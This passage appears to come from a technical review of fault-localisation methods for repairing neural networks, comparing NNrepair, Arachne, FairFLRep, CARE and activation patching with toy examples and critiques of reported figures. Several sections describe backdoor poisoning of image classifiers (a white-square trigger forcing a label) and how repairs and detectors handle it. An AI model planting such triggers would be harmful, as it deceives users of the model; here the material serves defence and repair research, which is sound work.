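Most correct answers also fail to match the pattern for their class. Usman and colleagues report that their chosen patterns had an average support of 1,013 to 2,502 inputs, out of about 6,000 per class, so a typical pattern covers between 17% and 42% of its class.

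Suppose the network classifies 5,800 of a class's 6,000 inputs correctly, and that 2,000 of the correct inputs and none of the 200 errors satisfy the pattern. Then 4,000 inputs violate the pattern, and 3,800 of them, or 95%, are correct. Violating the pattern is therefore weak evidence of an error, and the neuron that violates it may be in a state that is normal for another group of correct inputs.

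Like the activation scores, a pattern can single out a neuron that doesn't affect the output, such as A in the toy network.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Usman and colleagues tested NNrepair on three kinds of failure: ordinary errors, poisoned data and adversarial data. In the poisoned case, an attacker has trained the network to answer "7" (on MNIST) or "horse" (on CIFAR-10) whenever a white square appears in the corner of an image. In the adversarial case, small pixel changes calculated from the network's gradients push it towards a wrong answer. NNrepair raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data, 10.40 on adversarial data and 0.20 on ordinary data.

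The two large gains came from last-layer repair, which uses the edge score but no activation patterns.

| Test data | Accuracy before | Gain from inner-layer repair (patterns) | Gain from last-layer repair (no patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, weaker network | 96.34% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, ordinary, stronger network | 98.89% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 81.04% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
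| MNIST, poisoned | 10.38% | 1.81 | 45.56 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | 15.89% | 0.81 | 3.77 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 28.37% | 3.87 | 10.40 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 35.96% | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The gain of 45.56 points came with a loss of 3.11 points of accuracy on clean images, and the gain of 10.40 came with a loss of 3.14. Pattern-based repair barely changed the clean accuracy of the poisoned networks, but with adversarial MNIST data it lowered clean accuracy by 4.15 points, more than the repair gained.

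These figures are probably optimistic. Each is the best result from several settings, and the setting was chosen using the same test data that produced the result. The choice of setting made a large difference. On the poisoned MNIST network, two of the four ways of combining the last-layer experts gave no improvement. The experiments also did not compare the selected edges with randomly chosen ones, so we can't tell how much the edge score contributed.

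### Which failures leave a clear pattern

The spread from 0.20 to 45.56 partly reflects how many errors there were to correct, so it is not a direct measure of how clear a pattern each kind of failure leaves. The weaker MNIST network was wrong on 3.66% of ordinary images, and the poisoned one on 89.62% of poisoned images. As a share of the initial errors, the net gain from pattern-based repair was about 5% for ordinary errors, 5% for adversarial ones and 2% for poisoned ones. For last-layer repair, the shares were 0%, 15% and 51%.

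The last-layer results fit the idea that errors are easier to repair when they share a cause. Every poisoned image contains the same white square and gets the same wrong answer, so one small set of weight changes can help thousands of images. Ordinary errors may each have a different cause. But the repair corrected only 4% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 network's errors, so a shared cause isn't enough to make errors easy to repair.

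Detecting errors is a more direct test of whether the pattern exists, because it doesn't also require a successful repair. In *AntidoteRT*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) learned rules that separate poisoned images from correctly classified ones. These rules compare each neuron's activation with a learned threshold instead of only checking whether it is above 0. On new images, the rules caught 86% of the poisoned MNIST images and 83% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and wrongly flagged 0.9% and 1.7% of the clean ones.

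In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of rules to detect ordinary errors on CIFAR-10. At first the rules caught only 4.89% of the errors. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few errors to learn from. After they balanced the data, the rules caught 74% of the errors but also raised false alarms on 18% of the correct answers, so about half of all alarms were false. The two studies used different networks, but a false alarm rate ten times as high suggests that ordinary errors leave a much fainter pattern than a backdoor does.

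A fainter pattern can still be useful as a warning. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores the on/off patterns that occur during training and flags any new input whose pattern is not close to a stored one. The paper reports that the monitor catches a significant portion of misclassifications with few false alarms. It compares an input with the whole collection of patterns, whereas NNrepair relies on one pattern per class. The monitor can show that an input is unusual, but not which neuron is at fault.

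A clear pattern doesn't guarantee a good repair. Poisoned images are easy to recognise from the neurons' values, yet pattern-based repair corrected very few of them. This may be because NNrepair's on/off rules discard the sizes of the activations. It may also be because the weights that respond to the white square are in earlier layers, and the layer NNrepair repairs only reflects the square's effect.

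### One layer, and rules without guarantees

NNrepair changes one layer at a time to keep the constraints manageable. Sun and colleagues object that a fault may extend over several layers. In their own comparison on backdoor attacks, CARE reduced the success rate by 99.9% and NNrepair by 19.3%.

The patterns are also only generalisations from the inputs that produced them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe the current version of the rule-learning tool in *Prophecy*. One of its on/off rules for the digit 2 was right for all 917 training images that matched it. On test images, it was right 94.66% of the time and covered 18% of the 2s. They also tried to prove the rule within the range of values that those training images span. A solver ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and ran out of time on the other three.

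A provable rule may be much narrower than the learned one. For one ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found a pattern that more than 109,000 inputs satisfied. To prove that it implied the expected answer, they had to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

With many neurons and few errors, the rules can be worthless on new inputs. In the *Prophecy* experiments on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, rules were learned from 263,168 activations per image but only 48 errors and 300 correct answers. The rule for errors was perfect on the training images. Of the 11 test images that satisfied it, 4 (36%) were errors, compared with 33% of all test images. The rule for correct answers also did no better than chance.

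Solving the constraints took less than a minute per expert, but generating them took 15 to 60 minutes, and each network needed up to ten experts. At the last layer, Usman and colleagues used only five negatives, five positives and five weights per class in the basic setting, because the solver often found no solution with larger numbers. For the inner layer of the poisoned and adversarial CIFAR-10 networks, the calculation exceeded its time limit when they added 100 ordinary positives to protect existing behaviour.

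## Can gradients find weights that matter to the errors and not to the correct answers?

Unlike activation scores and patterns, gradients account for how a weight affects the answer. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. Arachne, a repair method by Sohn and colleagues, combines the gradient with a second score and computes both scores on inputs the network gets wrong and on inputs it gets right.

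### Arachne's two scores

Arachne scores individual weights rather than neurons. Its current version, from 2022, works in five steps.

1. It draws a random sample of positives, equal in number to the negatives.
2. For each weight, it computes the gradient loss, which is the absolute value of the gradient of the loss. It does this once on the negatives and once on the positives.
3. For each weight, it also computes the forward impact on both groups. For a weight wᵢ that leads from a neuron with average activation aᵢ into neuron j, this is [aᵢwᵢ ÷ Σₖ aₖwₖ] × (rate at which the output changes with neuron j's activation). The first factor is the weight's share of everything that flows into neuron j, and the second is neuron j's influence on the output.
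4. It combines the two groups for each score as (value on negatives) ÷ (1 + value on positives). The 1 prevents division by zero.
5. It keeps the weights on the Pareto front of the two ratios. A weight is on the front if no other weight beats it on both.

Sohn and colleagues use two scores because a weight that strongly influences the output is not necessarily responsible for the error. They interpret the gradient loss as responsibility for the error and the forward impact as influence on the output.

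Differential Evolution then searches for new values for the selected weights. It keeps a pool of 100 candidate settings and creates new ones by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if it scores at least as well. A candidate scores 1 point for each input the network classifies correctly and 1 ÷ (1 + loss) for each input it misclassifies. The negatives normally count ten times as much as the positives. Unlike the localisation, the search uses all available positives.

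### The scores in the three-neuron network

The toy network of three neurons is right when its score s is above 0. A suitable loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.31 on the positives (s = 1) and 1.31 on the negatives (s = −1). Its slope with respect to s is −0.27 on the positives and −0.73 on the negatives. The gradient for an outgoing weight is this slope times the neuron's activation. A has an activation of 4 on the negatives, so the gradient for its outgoing weight there is −0.73 × 4, or −2.92.

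For the forward impact, we take the absolute value of each contribution. On the negatives, B contributes −4 and C contributes 3, so B's share is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. The second factor is 1, because these weights feed directly into the score.

| Outgoing weight | Gradient loss, negatives | Gradient loss, positives | Gradient ratio | Impact, negatives | Impact, positives | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
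| A | 2.92 | 0 | **2.92** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| B | 1.46 | 0.27 | **1.15** | 0.57 | 0.40 | **0.41** |
| C | 0.73 | 0.27 | **0.58** | 0.43 | 0.60 | **0.27** |

B scores higher than C on both ratios, so C is not on the front. A has the highest gradient ratio and B the highest impact ratio, so both are on it. Their weights are the two that gave workable repairs earlier. B's weight produced the error, and changing A's weight corrects it without affecting the positives.

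The absolute values in the forward impact matter, but Arachne's published algorithm takes them only for the gradients. If we keep the signs, B's and C's contributions on the positives are −2 and 3, which add up to 1, so B's "share" is −2 and its denominator becomes 1 − 2 = −1. B's impact ratio is then −4. A now beats B on both scores, so B, the weight that caused the error, is excluded.

A's high gradient also shows that "responsibility" is a misleading name for this score, because A had no effect on the output. Its gradient is large because its activation on the negatives is 4, so changing its weight would reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to A's activation, rather than its weight, does reflect A's lack of effect. It is 0 because the output multiplies that activation by 0. Gradients for weights therefore help to find a good place for a change, which is what repair needs,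 but they do not identify the cause.

Keeping a Pareto front is more lenient than requiring high values on both scores, because the weight with the highest gradient ratio always qualifies, even if its forward impact is 0. If Arachne multiplied the two ratios instead, B would score 0.47, C 0.15 and A 0, so A, the repair without side effects, would rank last.

### How many weights the front keeps

On average, Arachne selected 7.6 weights in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 11.6 in one trained on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 in one trained on German traffic signs. The Fashion-MNIST network has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and about 79,400 weights, so Arachne selected roughly one in 10,000 of them.

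A front of about eight weights is roughly what we would expect even if the two scores were unrelated random numbers. If we sort the weights by the first score, the weight in position k is on the front only if its second score is the highest so far. With random scores, the probability of this is 1/k, so the expected size of the front is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/79,400, or about 12. The small front makes the search manageable, but it isn't evidence that errors come from only a few weights.

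### How much the positives count

In the toy network, dividing by the positives' values changes nothing, since the front would contain A and B even if we used only the negatives. In a real network the division may also have little effect, because of the 1 in the denominator.

Suppose one weight has a gradient loss of 0.010 on the negatives and 0.001 on the positives, and another has 0.011 on both. The first matters ten times as much to the errors as to the correct answers, while the second matters equally to both. Yet the second ranks higher, because its ratio is 0.011/1.011, or 0.01088, and the first's is 0.010/1.001, or 0.00999. When all the gradients are well below 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the ranking depends almost entirely on the negatives. The same can happen to the forward impact, since the average share is 0.002 if 500 weights lead into a neuron.

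Gradients on positives tend to be small because the loss is nearly flat when the network is confidently right. If s is 6 on a positive sample, the slope of the logistic loss is −0.0025. A weight on a neuron with an activation of 4 then has a gradient loss of only 0.01 on that sample, even though lowering the weight by 2 would take s from 6 to −2 and make the answer wrong.

The gradients of positive samples can also cancel each other out, because Arachne combines them before taking the absolute value. This can happen with the toy network's extra positive sample, which has activations of 0, 2 and 1 and a correct score below 0. With only two negatives, Arachne would sample two positives. If it picked this one and one of the original positives, the gradients for B's weight would be 0.54 and −0.27, which average 0.13. B's gradient ratio would rise from 1.15 to 1.29, making B look safer to change,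 even though raising its weight enough to correct the negatives would now make the network get the new sample wrong. Taking absolute values before averaging would instead lower the ratio to 1.04, correctly making B look less safe to change.

The difficulty is deeper on the data that trained the network. Training ideally ends where no small change to any weight would lower the total loss. At that point, each weight's gradients over all the training samples add up to 0, so its total on the positives is equal and opposite to its total on the negatives. Any small change that helps the negatives therefore harms the positives by the same total amount, though the harm may be spread over so many samples that none becomes misclassified. No weight matters only to the errors, and the positives' gradients add no information to the ranking. Real training only approximates this, and Arachne's main experiments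 used images that the network had not trained on, for which the totals do not cancel exactly. Still, the better the training data represent new inputs, the less a small weight change can help the negatives without harming the positives.

Arachne's repairs did cause damage of this kind. The CIFAR-10 network's most common error was to mistake cats for dogs. With the standard weighting of ten to one, a repair aimed at this error raised accuracy on new images of cats by 40 percentage points and lowered it on dogs by 37. With equal weighting, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on cats and fell by 3.8 on dogs. The selected weights mattered to the correct answers about dogs as well as to the errors about cats, and much of the repair just moved the boundary between the two classes.

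### The 2019 version

The first version of Arachne, described in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), considered only the weights that lead into the output layer. It ranked these by gradient and kept a fixed number from the top. From those, it took the Pareto front of the gradient and a simpler forward impact, the weight times the activation of the neuron before it. It computed both scores from the negatives alone.

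| | 2019 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights considered | Last layer | All layers |
| Samples used to locate weights | Negatives | Negatives and an equal number of positives |
| Samples used to search for new values | Both | Both |
| Search algorithm | Particle swarm optimisation | Differential Evolution |

The criticism that Arachne ignores the positives when it locates weights is therefore true only of the 2019 version. Even that version used them in the repair stage, where a candidate scored higher for leaving correct answers intact. That version reduced the most common error of a CIFAR-10 network by 27.5%. *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, describes the later version.

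Other papers sometimes mix the 2019 and 2022 versions of Arachne. For example, *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) describes an Arachne that samples positives, as in 2022, but scores only the last layer, as in 2019. Results reported for "Arachne" may therefore come from different methods.

### Why a gradient can mislead

A gradient is the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, so it reliably predicts only the effect of small changes. In the toy network, the loss on the negatives is 1.31, and A's gradient on them is −2.92. Raising A's weight by 0.5 lowers this loss by 1.00. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.46, which would take the loss to −0.15, although this loss cannot be negative. The predicted fall is almost 50% too large, even though the output depends on A's weight in a simple way.

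This matters because Arachne's search can change weights by large amounts. It draws the starting values for each selected weight from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights in that layer. A weight that was unusually large may therefore start the search at a typical value, far from where Arachne measured its gradient.

Inactive neurons cause a more serious failure. While a ReLU neuron is off, a small change to an incoming weight has no effect. Suppose we add a neuron D to the toy network, with an outgoing weight of 5 and one incoming weight of −0.1 from an input that equals 1 on the negatives. D's sum is −0.1, so its output and the gradients for both of its weights are 0. Raising the incoming weight to 0.4 would make D output 0.4, add 2 to s and correct the error, even though that weight's gradient is 0. In Arachne, only the forward impact could put that incoming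 weight on the front.

Some activation functions have the same problem at the other end of their range. A sigmoid neuron, whose output lies between 0 and 1, is saturated when its sum is far from 0. At a sum of 10, it outputs 0.99995 and its slope is 0.00005. If such a neuron is wrongly on, the gradients of its incoming weights are almost 0, although a large enough change to those weights would switch it off. Ranking neurons by gradient can therefore put those most firmly in the wrong state last.

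In experiments, gradients alone gave uneven results. Sun and colleagues used gradients to pick the same number of neurons as their intervention-based method, CARE, and then ran the same repair search on both selections.

- On fairness, the gradient-based repairs met the target but lost accuracy.
- On backdoors, they improved performance by less than 30%.
- On safety rules, they improved two ACAS Xu networks by more than 90%, but a third still broke its rule on 99% of the test samples.

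Sun and colleagues conclude that gradient-based localisation is unstable and often ineffective. They were comparing it with their own method, which could have biased the comparison, but the results on the three safety networks differ too much for a small bias to explain. An inactive or saturated neuron could produce such all-or-nothing results, but Sun and colleagues did not check for one.

On CIFAR-10, Arachne corrected more of the targeted errors with gradients alone than with gradients and forward impact together (13.6% against 10.8%), but its break rate was higher (5.9% against 3.1%), and the network ended up with 103 fewer correct answers instead of 14 fewer. (The paper's text gives the lower break rate as 0.3%, but its table and the net change in correct answers fit 3.1%.) The difference was much smaller on the other two datasets. Adding the forward impact also helped to find deliberately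 altered weights on two of three networks.

Sohn and colleagues suspect that gradients select weights with a small forward impact, which then need larger changes and so disturb other inputs more. The toy network is a counterexample, because A has no forward impact, yet its weight needs a smaller change than B's. The effect of changing a weight depends on the activation it multiplies and on what happens later in the network, and the gradient already includes both. Forward impact adds the weight's current size, which doesn't alter that effect. The gradient-only method also apparently ranked weights by their gradients on the negatives without dividing by the positives. If so, the comparison removed both the forward impact and the division, and either removal could explain the extra damage.

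### Repairing with little data

*Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presents I-REPAIR, a gradient-based method for cases where the original training set is not available. I-REPAIR starts from a finite set of misclassified inputs and compares gradients to find weights that can correct them with little effect on correctly classified inputs. It then tunes those weights locally and aims to change accuracy on the correctly classified inputs as little as possible.

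Gradients are better suited to small local adjustments than to Arachne's search, because small adjustments stay close to the point where the slope is accurate. Henriksen and colleagues report that I-REPAIR reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 90% compared with other leading repair methods. This is the best case, and it is relative to the other method's loss, so it could mean losing 1 percentage point instead of 10, or 0.1 instead of 1. Either result would support the idea that gradients can guide a repair away from the correct answers, but would not show that the selected weights caused the errors.

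### Locating weights behind unfair errors

Fairness is a harder test, because the aim is to correct one group's errors without adding errors to another's. Sohn and colleagues tried Arachne on a network that classifies faces as male or female and had been trained mostly on men's faces. They used 18 misclassified images of women as negatives. The repair lowered the error rate on women from 13.2% to 11.5% but raised it on men from 2.7% to 5.6%, so the gap narrowed mainly because the network became worse on men. If the test images had the same mix as the full dataset, in which 22% of the faces are female, the net increase in errors on men was about six times the decrease on women.

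FairFLRep, the method of Openja and colleagues, adapts Arachne's scores to this problem. It divides both the negatives and the positives into a disadvantaged group and a favoured group, and considers only last-layer weights. For each weight, it computes

score = Wₙ × g(negatives, disadvantaged) ÷ [1 + g(negatives, favoured)] − Wₚ × g(positives, disadvantaged) ÷ [1 + g(positives, favoured)]

where g is either the gradient loss or the forward impact. This gives two scores per weight, and FairFLRep keeps the Pareto front as before. The factors Wₙ and Wₚ measure how unequal the network's results are. Openja and colleagues define them through expected and observed probabilities, but the definitions simplify to

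- Wₙ = error rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ error rate of the favoured group
- Wₚ = accuracy on the favoured group ÷ accuracy on the disadvantaged group

In the worked example, a network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men. Wₙ is 60% ÷ 20%, or 3, and Wₚ is 80% ÷ 40%, or 2.

Subtracting the positives' term avoids one weakness of Arachne's ratio. Of the two weights from before, one has gradients of 0.010 on the negatives and 0.001 on the positives, and the other has 0.011 on both. If these values are for the disadvantaged group and the favoured group's gradients are also small, the denominators are close to 1 and the scores are about 3 × 0.010 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.028 and 3 × 0.011 − 2 × 0.011 = 0.011. The weight that matters mainly to the errors now ranks first. But the comparison between groups now has the same weakness, because the favoured group's gradients hardly affect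 the ranking when the denominators are close to 1. A weight that is important to that group's correct answers therefore gets little protection.

The repair stage does not add this protection. FairFLRep's search minimises only a chosen measure of unfairness, such as the difference between groups in how often they receive the favourable answer. FairFLRep therefore uses positives to protect accuracy only in the scoring, whereas the 2019 version of Arachne used them for this only in the search.

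The results reflect this choice. Openja and colleagues compared FairFLRep with Arachne by repairing gender classifiers in 32 settings, which combined two network designs, four sets of face images and four measures of unfairness. They ran each repair 30 times. FairFLRep produced fairer networks than Arachne in 29 of the 32 comparisons, but its networks were less accurate in 19 and more accurate in 10.

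They also combined Arachne's scores with FairFLRep's fairness search, to separate the effect of localisation from that of the search. FairFLRep was fairer than this hybrid in only 7 of the 32 comparisons and tied with it in 23. Accuracy was tied in 26. Most of the improvement over Arachne therefore came from searching for fairness, and the new scores added little. A second hybrid used the activation-based formula D* to choose the neurons. The paper reports 15 wins and 4 losses on fairness for FairFLRep against this second hybrid, so gradients did have some advantage over activation counts.

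The choice of weights seemed to matter more when the unfairness concerned an attribute other than the one the network predicts, as when a gender classifier works less well for older people. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the hybrid with Arachne's scores made the networks less fair on all four measures, while FairFLRep made them fairer. In this setting, FairFLRep compares the two predicted classes instead of negatives and positives. By the paper's definitions, it scores only correctly classified samples, and the errors affect the ranking only through the factors that measure inequality. FairFLRep's scores thus helped most clearly where they did not use the gradients of the errors.

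## Do interventions find causes that activations and gradients miss?

An activation score records what a neuron did, and a gradient predicts what a very small change would do. An intervention changes a neuron by any amount and measures the effect, so it catches effects that a gradient misses. Suppose neuron E feeds a ReLU neuron F, which outputs 3 − E when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the score includes twice F's output. E is 1 on the positives and 5 on the negatives, so F outputs 2 on the positives and 0 on the negatives. The gradient for E on the negatives is 0 because F is off, but setting E to 1 switches F on and raises the score by 4.

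### The network as a causal model

CARE, the repair method of Sun and colleagues, treats a network as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Sun and colleagues use a medicine as an example. A patient's age affects both whether they get the medicine and how well they recover, so comparing patients who took it with those who didn't mixes the effect of the medicine with the effect of age. The do-operator, written do(x = β), means setting x to β regardless of its usual causes. In this example, it means giving people the medicine regardless of their age.

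In a causal model of a neural network, the variables are the neurons, and each equation is a neuron's weighted sum and activation function. We know every equation and can set any neuron to any value, whereas medical researchers rarely know the equations and can't carry out most of the interventions they want.

When a network makes more errors on dark photographs, a neuron that responds to brightness can seem to cause the errors even if it doesn't. Holding that neuron at the same value on every photograph separates its effect from the effect of the lighting.

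### CARE's score

For a treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't get, the average causal effect on an outcome y is E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)], where E stands for the average. A neuron can take many values, so Sun and colleagues use a single term instead:

score of neuron x = E[y | do(x = β)]

Here y measures the misbehaviour, and its definition depends on the defect.

- For unfairness, they take pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. y is the gap between the network's outputs for the favourable answer.
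- For a backdoor, y is the output for the class that the attacker wants.
- For a safety rule, y is the output for the desired class. (In the ACAS Xu networks, the manoeuvre with the lowest output wins, so a high value counts against the right answer.)

To estimate the score, CARE holds one neuron at β, runs the network on a sample of inputs and averages y. It does this for every hidden neuron, ranks them by score, and passes the top 10% to the repair stage. Because it always selects 10%, CARE passes neurons to repair even if none scores much higher than the rest.

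Particle swarm optimisation then searches for new weights for those neurons. It minimises

(1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts. CARE protects the positives only through this accuracy term. Sun and colleagues write that their localisation targets the misbehaviour "without altering other behaviors", but the score does not measure any other behaviour. If a backdoor forces the answer "7", a neuron that detects real sevens also raises the output for 7 and can get a high score, although changing it may spoil correct answers.

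### A worked example with census data

Sun and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The probability of a favourable prediction differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, which exceeded the strict limit of 1 point that Sun and colleagues set.

CARE generated 12,400 samples and scored all the hidden neurons in 120 seconds. A few neurons scored much higher than the rest, including the 11th in the third hidden layer and the 3rd in the fifth. CARE selected the top 13 and searched for new weights with α set to 0.8. The search stopped after 17 rounds because the last ten had brought no improvement. The gap fell by 0.6 points to 0.7, and accuracy fell by about 2 points, from 0.88 to 0.86.

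### Results on three kinds of defect

In six fairness repairs on three networks, CARE reduced unfairness by 61.9% on average. The best repair cut the gap between age groups in a credit network from 6.59 points to 0.05. Three of the six left a gap above the 1-point limit, the largest being 3.74 points, though Sun and colleagues describe all the repairs as successful.

CARE repaired only the dense layers of three image classifiers with backdoors. The attack's success rate fell from over 98% to under 1%, and accuracy hardly changed. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they reconstructed an approximate one and used it to measure the success rate. The figures don't directly show how well the attacker's real trigger still works.

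They also repaired three ACAS Xu networks and tested each on 10,000 inputs where it had broken a safety rule and 10,000 that it had handled correctly. After repair, each network broke the rule on at most 0.65% of the first group and on none of the second.

CARE did much better than NNrepair on backdoors and lost less accuracy (1.5% against 5.9%). But the two methods differ in how they search for new weights as well as in how they choose which weights to change, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of interventions. Choosing individual neurons made little difference on the ACAS Xu networks. CARE improved them by 99.6%, and PRDNN, which repairs a whole layer by linear programming, improved them by 97.4%.

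### The same search with other neurons

The comparison with gradients mentioned earlier is a more direct test, because Sun and colleagues kept the search the same and changed only how they chose the neurons. They also tried choosing neurons at random, and letting the search change every weight in no more time than CARE had. The table shows their average results for each kind of defect.

| Neurons chosen by | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
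|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's score | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | 99.8% |
| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random choice | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| No selection (all weights) | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

The gradient's average of 36% on safety rules comes from results of 92.5%, 14.5% and 0.04% on three networks. The figures given earlier come from the paper's text, which reports more than 90% for gradients on two of these networks and so contradicts the paper's table. Sun and colleagues corrected a sampling bug for one network after their first experiments, and the text may still give the old result.

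On fairness, changing random neurons removed more of the unfairness than changing the ones CARE picked, but it also lowered accuracy much more. Making a network less accurate can easily make it fairer, since a network that gives everybody the same answer treats all groups equally. The backdoor and safety results are better evidence for CARE's ranking, because changing the neurons it picked removed far more of the misbehaviour than changing random ones, without losing more accuracy.

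The test favours CARE in one respect, because Sun and colleagues chose α for each network based on CARE's performance, then used the same α for the other selections. They also did not test activation scores, so the experiment can't show whether interventions find better neurons than a low-compute comparison of activations would.

The review *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* describes CCBR, a successor to CARE that also traces faults with counterfactuals. It lists CCBR's limitations as heavy computation, lower accuracy in some cases and uncertain usefulness on larger networks.

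### The value chosen can reverse the ranking

Sun and colleagues do not state which value of β they used, although the ranking can depend on it. In the toy network of three neurons, a score s below 0 is an error on the negatives, so we can take y = −s as the misbehaviour. Without any intervention, y is 1. Holding each neuron at β on the negatives gives these scores:

| β | A | B | C | Ranked first |
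|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 4 | C |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | A and C |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | A and B |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −8 | B |

B causes the errors, but it ranks first only if β is high. When β is 0, B is switched off, the misbehaviour disappears, and B ranks last. C then ranks first because the network needs it for the right answer. An intervention always shows the true effect of the change it makes, but this helps locate the cause of an error only if the change is relevant to that error.

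A better choice is to set each neuron on the negatives to its average on the positives. In the toy network, only the intervention on B corrects the error, as before. Neurons should then be ranked by how much intervening on each one reduces the misbehaviour. This scoring uses the positives only as a source of normal values, so it does not measure how much the correct answers depend on each neuron.

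Gradients alone would be misleading here. The slope of s with respect to activation is 0 for A, −2 for B and 3 for C, so C has the largest effect per unit. But C has the same value on both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. Multiplying each slope by the neuron's change from positives to negatives gives 0, −2 and 0, which matches the intervention results. This method is exact only while the slope stays constant, and it fails for neuron E.

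### Activation patching

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains activation patching, an intervention used in interpretability research, with two inputs to a language model, "The manager" and "The managers". The singular should be followed by "is" and the plural by "are". Researchers run the model on the plural and store the activation of one component. They then run it on the singular, replace that component's activation with the stored one, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "is" to "are". The component can be a neuron, a whole layer or an attention head, which is a part of a transformer that carries information from one word to another.

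Other versions use 0, an average over many texts, or random noise as the replacement. Random noise is the basis of causal tracing. Mueller considers 0 unprincipled unless it is the component's normal resting value. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different ways of corrupting the input or measuring the output can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into abnormal behaviour, which would make the conclusions unreliable.

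Patching works best with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Backdoors provide such pairs, because the same image exists with and without the trigger. A misclassified photograph of a cat has no matching image to patch from, and using the average activations over all correctly classified cats instead may combine activations that never occur together.

To investigate an error, we can also patch a neuron's normal value into a run that fails, or its faulty value into a run that succeeds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric, since one tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and the other whether it is sufficient. In the toy network, both directions identify B, but they can disagree when neurons act together.

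### Neurons that act together or back each other up

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two nodes, P and Q, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we treat an output of 1 as the error, both nodes are 1 on the inputs that produce the error and 0 on the others. Setting P to 0 on one of the error inputs doesn't change the output, because Q is still 1, and the same is true with the nodes swapped. Changing one node at a time therefore gives each a score of 0, although together they cause every error.

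If the error instead requires both nodes to be 1, setting either one to 0 removes it. Each then gets full credit.

| How the error arises | Effect of restoring P alone on a negative | Effect of corrupting P alone on a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Either P or Q is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both P and Q are needed | 1 | 0 |

For repair, restoring one neuron at a time works well when two neurons are both needed to produce an error, because changing either one corrects it. The method fails completely when either neuron alone can produce the error, because a repair has to change both and the score identifies neither. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) acknowledges that, in its own experiments on attention heads, single interventions overcount joint causes and undercount redundant ones.

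This kind of redundancy occurs in real networks. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the end. If researchers disable them, backup heads copy the name instead. The backups score low when patched one at a time, and researchers found them only by disabling combinations of heads, guided by a theory of what the heads did.

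Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the size of the problem. They write Y for the output, a for the original input and a′ for the comparison input, and M for the component's activation. Restoring and corrupting then differ by an interaction term:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

In Y(a′, M(a)), for instance, the network runs on a′ while the component keeps its value from a. If a is a negative and a′ is a positive, the interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either node is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both are needed. The score includes this interaction when researchers run the network on a and give the component its value from a′, so a negative interaction can cause the test to miss a component. When a is a negative, this is the restoring test, and P therefore scores 0 when either node is enough. In the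 name task, a was a normal sentence and a′ an altered one, so the same test put corrupted values into a normal run. A negative interaction lowered the scores of the backup heads. The reverse test, which restores normal values in a corrupted run, leaves the interaction out, but it gives scores near 0 to some heads that matter only while others are active.

The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component changes between the two inputs, how much the rest of the network changes, and how sharply the later layers curve. It is 0 when the later computation is a straight-line function, as in the toy network. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two tests ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task, where the inputs were less similar, the correlation was about 0.51,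 and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. In repair, ordinary negatives and positives are entirely different images, so interactions are likely to be large.

Scores for individual components also fail to predict the effect of changing several components at once, as any repair of more than one neuron does. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disabling all 144 attention heads harmed the name task less than disabling only the 26 heads thought to perform it.

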